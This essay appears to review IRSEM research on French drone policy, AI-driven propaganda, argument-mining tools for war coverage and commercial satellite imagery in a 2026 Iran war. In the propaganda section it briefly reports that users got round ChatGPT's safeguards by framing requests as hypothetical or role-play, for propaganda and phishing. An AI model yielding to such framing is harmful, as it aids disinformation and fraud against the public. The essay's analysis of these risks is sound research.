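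According to *La guerre des drones*, a July 2026 report by three senators (Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc, 2026), Ukraine made 4.5 million drones in 2025, could make more than 10 million in 2026, and uses nearly 15,000 a day. France has a few thousand drones. On average, each side takes only six weeks to find an answer to the other's new technology.

At that speed, a country could own a drone's design and control every part of it, yet still be unable to replace its losses or change the software before enemy jamming made the drone useless. Sovereignty in this kind of war therefore also depends on how fast companies can produce and modify drones, and on where the parts come from. Small drones use many commercial components, often Chinese, so a drone assembled in France may still depend on foreign suppliers.

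France's original 2024-2030 spending programme set aside €5 billion for drones, nearly 90% of it for a few large programmes, including the Eurodrone, a combat drone and a system for clearing sea mines. By 2026 the ministry had spent only 28% of the money. The updated programme raises the drone budget to €8.4 billion, or 1.92% of planned defence spending. Le Gleut and colleagues also found that France would spend only €490 million on drones of the €15.1 billion it had obtained under SAFE, an EU loan scheme for defence.

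They contrasted the original share of 1.25% with the 80% of Russian losses in Ukraine caused by drones. The comparison is striking but not very fair, because the French budget also pays for salaries, nuclear weapons and a navy, and France, unlike Ukraine, has no land border with Russia. The slow spending is better evidence for their case, because it suggests that money alone would not have solved the problem.

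The senators want robots and AI to become the backbone of France's conventional forces. They proposed new test centres, simpler purchasing and a programme of at least €1 billion to connect drones with command systems, AI and satellite links. They also want the state to keep ordering from smaller French companies after the war in Ukraine, when Ukrainian manufacturers, now a model for French industry, will look for customers abroad and become competitors.

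France still needs a MALE drone, because a small attack drone cannot watch a stretch of sea for a day. The updated programme still provides for a "sovereign" replacement for the Reapers. France has therefore given up planned purchases of a delayed European aircraft in favour of cheaper, unproven French ones. The Aarok was still in development in June 2026. If it is also late, French forces will depend on the Reaper for longer, which the European projects were supposed to prevent.

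Sovereignty has also taken on a more national meaning. Lavallée and Zubeldia saw European cooperation as the way to share costs that a single country would struggle to pay. Article 1 of the *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026), which updates the military programme and adds €36 billion for 2026 to 2030, gives preference to French industry wherever possible. It also favours sovereign supply chains, with European ones as the second choice. This national preference may work for small drones, which many companies can afford to develop. It is riskier for large aircraft, which are expensive to develop, because France alone may not buy enough of them to spread the cost.

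### Chinese and American competition

In 2018 Lavallée and Zubeldia mentioned China only briefly, as a new competitor in military drones and as the home of companies entering the civil market. IRSEM has since returned to the subject in Loro Horta's brief *China's Drone Mania* (2022) and at the March 2026 seminar on China's military aviation industry. At the seminar, Ariane Thévenet described work on AI for combat aircraft, which suggests that China no longer competes mainly on price. However, the talk covered projects at one aircraft plant and is not evidence of how well the systems work.

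IRSEM's deputy director, Benoît Rademacher, has given evidence to the Assemblée nationale about the war economy, the French term for preparing industry to produce weapons faster and in larger numbers. None of the institute's recent studies is about how France buys or makes drones, although Samuel Faure's arrival in the armament team may change that.

In late November 2026, France began a pact with its defence industry to build up defences against drones. The junior defence minister, Alice Rufo, called the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East a "quite brutal reality check" (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France kicks off defense-industry pact to build up counter-drone efforts*).

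A week later, the choice between an American drone now and a French one later came up again over combat drones that fly alongside fighters. General Jérôme Bellanger, head of the French air force, was considering three large American manufacturers for a series of tests, according to La Lettre's *La tentation américaine du général Bellanger met Dassault sur la défensive* (2026). Dassault objected on grounds of sovereignty. La Lettre added that the company wanted to protect future Rafale sales and would have no suitable drone by 2028.

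## AI and commercial data in information warfare

IRSEM's own work on AI has mostly been about information warfare rather than weapons. Information warfare is the use of information, true or false, to sway an opponent's public or mislead its leaders. The institute published a brief on AI-generated propaganda in 2023 and coordinated CIGAIA, which used AI to analyse arguments about the war in Ukraine. A related brief from May 2026 is about access to data rather than AI, specifically commercial satellite images that can help an enemy choose targets.

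### Cheap propaganda

Dusan Bozalka wrote *Information Warfare in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (IRSEM, 2023) as a doctoral student in residence at IRSEM, less than eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He drew on a NATO conference on strategic communications in Riga and on recent news.

Bozalka mainly argued that language models reduce the cost of foreign propaganda. Propagandists used to need people who knew the target country's language and politics. A language model can write for several countries and social groups at once, and it can help program fake websites and networks of automated accounts that make a message look popular. OpenAI had built safeguards into ChatGPT, but users could get round them by presenting a request as hypothetical or as a role-play. Bozalka also expected criminals to benefit by writing more convincing phishing emails.

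Bozalka was pessimistic about defence. In 2023 people recognised AI output mainly by its mistakes, such as distorted hands, improbable statistics, or error messages that bots had posted by accident. He thought AI could save specialists time by sorting the manipulations they found, but could not detect manipulation. Yet one of his remedies was software that would recognise machine-written text by combining machine learning with stylometry, the study of recurring habits in writing. Such software can at best show that a machine wrote a text, not that the text is false or that a foreign state is behind it, and many honest people now write with AI. His other proposals avoid this problem. He wanted companies to share data with researchers and be accountable for the use of their tools in disinformation, and governments to warn the public about false stories before they spread.

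The visual clues are much less useful now that image generators rarely get hands wrong. The argument about cost holds up better, but cheap text is only one part of an influence operation. According to the French general secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN), the Russian operation Storm-1516 first releases its stories through throwaway accounts and supposed whistle-blowers, third parties who post the material, and a network called CopyCop. AI can make the stories and accounts cheaper to produce, but the operators still want intermediaries whom readers might believe.

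Other things besides AI have also changed since 2022. According to SGDSN's *Guerre en Ukraine*, which covers three years of Russian information operations, the state media RT and Sputnik partly went underground, and new operations joined those that existed before the invasion. More Russian activity is therefore weak evidence of AI's effect. Bozalka also gave no evidence that AI-written propaganda persuades more people than the older kind.

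At a seminar IRSEM held in June 2026, the Singapore researcher Alan Chong said that some people form their opinions from catchy headlines alone. He cited YouTube thumbnails about clashes between Iran and the United States, in which the sight of a drone is enough to convey power.

### How argument mining works

Yves Auffret's partners in the CIGAIA project were the French air force academy's research centre and I3S, a computer science laboratory near Nice. In *Controversy and influence in the Ukraine war*, Auffret wrote that the team planned to map controversies in English and French, label a set of texts by hand and design an algorithm to analyse the arguments in them. The final product would be a decision-support tool showing which actors were using which arguments. The national research agency put CIGAIA on the reserve list of its 2022 call on "cognitive warfare" (ANR, 2022) and later gave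 it €254,541.

The technique is argument mining, which automatically extracts claims from text, along with the reasons given for them and the links of support or attack between them. *Argumentation Mining in News Articles Related to the War in Ukraine*, a set of instructions for human annotators, explains it in detail. The instructions are on the website of Mariana Chaves, a research engineer who has worked at I3S since April 2023 and, according to her profile on the site, analyses press coverage of the war. They probably belong to CIGAIA, because the subject, laboratory and dates match.

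In an invented exchange, one columnist writes that Europe should send Ukraine more air-defence missiles because they keep the power stations running. Another replies that Europe should keep its missiles because its stocks are low and it has already given half of them away.

The annotator first cuts the text into segments that each have a subject and a verb, leaving out linking words such as "because". The annotator then marks each segment as a claim, which the writer wants readers to accept, or a premise, which is a reason or piece of evidence. Segments that are neither stay unmarked. Finally, the annotator draws the links.

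| Segment | Type | Link |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Europe should send Ukraine more air-defence missiles | Claim | None |
| 2. They keep the power stations running | Premise | Supports 1 |
| 3. Europe should keep its missiles | Claim | Attacks 1 |
| 4. Its own stocks are low | Premise | Supports 3 |
| 5. It has already given half of them away | Premise | Supports 4 |

Each segment can support or attack only one other segment, although several can link to the same one. Low stocks also count against the first columnist's claim, but the annotator has to choose the more relevant link. The result is easier to read but leaves out part of the argument.

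Once people have labelled enough articles, developers can train a model to predict the same segments, types and links, and test it on articles not used in training. Applied to thousands of articles, the model could show which arguments are spreading and which go unanswered.

It would not show whether Europe's stocks really are low. The instructions include a speech in which Vladimir Putin says that Bolshevik Russia created modern Ukraine, as an example of a text with many claims and supporting reasons. Propaganda can be as well structured as any other argument, so a person still has to check the facts.

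Analysts also need to know who made each statement. In another example, the Ukrainian defence ministry posts a video that supposedly shows a Russian plane being shot down, but the images are from a video game. The annotators keep both statements but leave out the words crediting the BBC journalist who exposed the error. They may also link statements regardless of who made them. A tool meant to map actors would have to identify the speakers in a separate step.

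Slogans are another gap, because a phrase without a verb, such as "The desire to 'denazify' countries", counts as neither a claim nor a premise. This rule is sensible for newspaper articles but seriously limits the study of propaganda, which often relies on slogans and pictures. Human analysts would have to cover those, and judge irony, intent and whether anybody was persuaded.

### CIGAIA's results

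In its closing announcement, IRSEM said CIGAIA had produced significant scientific results on controversies and on methods for extracting arguments, and had shown the value of combining human expertise with AI. This is the project's own assessment. IRSEM gave no accuracy scores and did not say whether the team had finished the decision-support tool. The work took about a year longer than the planned 30 months.

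I3S researchers published two related papers, which may not be CIGAIA work, on fallacies, or arguments that look valid but rest on faulty reasoning. Goffredo, Chaves Espinoza and colleagues (2023), in *Argument-based Detection and Classification of Fallacies in Political Debates*, used the structure of arguments to find and classify fallacies. Chaves, Cabrio and Villata (2025), in *FALCON*, studied tweets about COVID-19. Experts labelled the tweets for six fallacies, including appeals to fear, personal attacks and false dilemmas, and a tweet could have several labels. The dataset also records how tweets relate to one another, so researchers can follow fallacies through a conversation. Chaves and her colleagues compared language models on these data and proposed a new one that adds hand-designed features to two neural networks. A high score on American-style debates or pandemic tweets would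 be weak evidence that a program can analyse coverage of the war in Ukraine.

Other researchers have shown that models needing only a few labelled examples can code the claims in the German debate about sending arms to Ukraine (*Few-shot learning for automated content analysis*, 2023).

The harder problem is getting a model to work on kinds of text it was not trained on. *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (2025) states in its subtitle that the best models "learn datasets, not arguments", meaning that they may pick up patterns specific to their training texts and fail on others. In *From Debates to Diplomacy*, Poiaganova and Stede (2025) took models trained on American presidential debates and tested them on speeches to the UN Security Council. Touché's competition *Generalizability of Argument Identification in Context 2026* (2026) encouraged teams to build systems that could recognise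 arguments in unfamiliar datasets without relying on telltale words. CIGAIA faces the same problem if its model was trained on newspapers, because it aimed to study online controversies, and social media posts are shorter and less tidy.

Researchers now use general language models for some of this work. For *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* (2026), they used prompts to extract arguments from debates on Ukraine, the Middle East and migration, described the first results as noisy, and had people verify them. A purpose-built algorithm is therefore less valuable than it was when CIGAIA began. CIGAIA's hand-labelled articles may stay useful for longer, since researchers could use them to measure how often the general models are wrong.

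### Satellite images in the Iran war

Béatrice Hainaut, IRSEM's space researcher, is an air force captain who previously served at the French Space Command, according to IRSEM's *CNE Béatrice HAINAUT*. In *Quand la « transparence » devient une menace* ("When 'transparency' becomes a threat"), Hainaut (2026) examined the sale of satellite images during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

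Iran struck American bases around the Persian Gulf but had limited observation satellites of its own. Russia had supplied one of them, Khayyam, ready to use, as Nicolas Pillet explained in another IRSEM brief that month. Hainaut considers it established that Russia and China also gave Iran support from space. American officials were more worried that Iran could use unclassified images sold by Western companies.

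A military base's location is fixed and usually public, but a recent satellite image can show which aircraft have arrived and where they are parked. Another image taken after an attack shows what is still intact. Ifri (2026) warned that buyers can use commercial satellite data for targeting and assessing strikes, and that AI lets them combine data from many sources quickly and cheaply. AI therefore makes the images more useful to attackers, although they still have to obtain them.

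In early March, CNN used images from two American companies, Planet Labs and Vantor, to report that Iran had targeted nine American military positions in less than 48 hours. Planet then delayed its images of Iran, the Gulf, American bases and existing conflict zones by 96 hours, and later by 14 days, for everyone except the American authorities. Planet said it was acting on its own initiative to keep adversaries from using the images against allied personnel and civilians. Vantor introduced checks on new requests. In early April, Planet suspended distribution indefinitely at the American government's explicit request.

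These restrictions were only loosely voluntary, because both companies have large contracts with the American government. They also came after the images had been released. A Democratic member of the House of Representatives objected that troops' safety could not depend on companies' goodwill after the fact.

The US government has a stronger power, known as shutter control. Under a 1992 law, companies need a licence to operate imaging satellites, and the licence lets the government cite national security to stop them from taking or distributing images. Officials hesitate to use this power formally because doing so might violate the First Amendment's free-speech protections. In Afghanistan in 2001, the Pentagon avoided the problem by buying exclusive rights to all high-resolution images of the war zone. That is harder to repeat when more companies in more countries sell such images.

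Resellers also make it difficult to trace images, because they buy from several operators. Before the war began, the Chinese company MizarVision published images of American preparations in Jordan and the Gulf. Some analysts thought the images looked like those of Western suppliers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, accused Airbus of supplying images to MizarVision and said their publication had helped Iran attack Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia on 27 March. The attack damaged five American tanker aircraft. Airbus replied that it had given no images of the Middle East to any Chinese entity.

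The origin of the images remains unclear, which supports Hainaut's point about tracing. The link Moolenaar draws between the images and the attack is weaker, because images published before 28 February could have shown that tankers used the base, but not where five of them stood a month later.

France has a clearer legal basis. A 2008 law lets the SGDSN control the distribution of satellite data and restrict the primary operators, the companies at the start of the chain. The law is harder to apply to foreign resellers further down the chain.

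Hainaut says little about what the public loses. Without the images in CNN's report, for example, viewers would have depended more on what the warring governments chose to tell them. Planet's delays denied the press the full access that American authorities kept. European newsrooms that buy images from American companies are exposed to the same decisions, much as European air forces are with American drones.

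The military benefit of an American blackout on satellite images depends on Iran being unable to get them elsewhere. By Hainaut's own account, China now has enough good satellites to support targeting, so the blackout may hurt journalists more than it hurts Iran. A delay of a few days is easier to justify, because many of the aircraft in an image will have moved by the time it is released, but journalists can still use it to check what was hit. An indefinite suspension adds less protection than it seems to, since older images already show runways and buildings.
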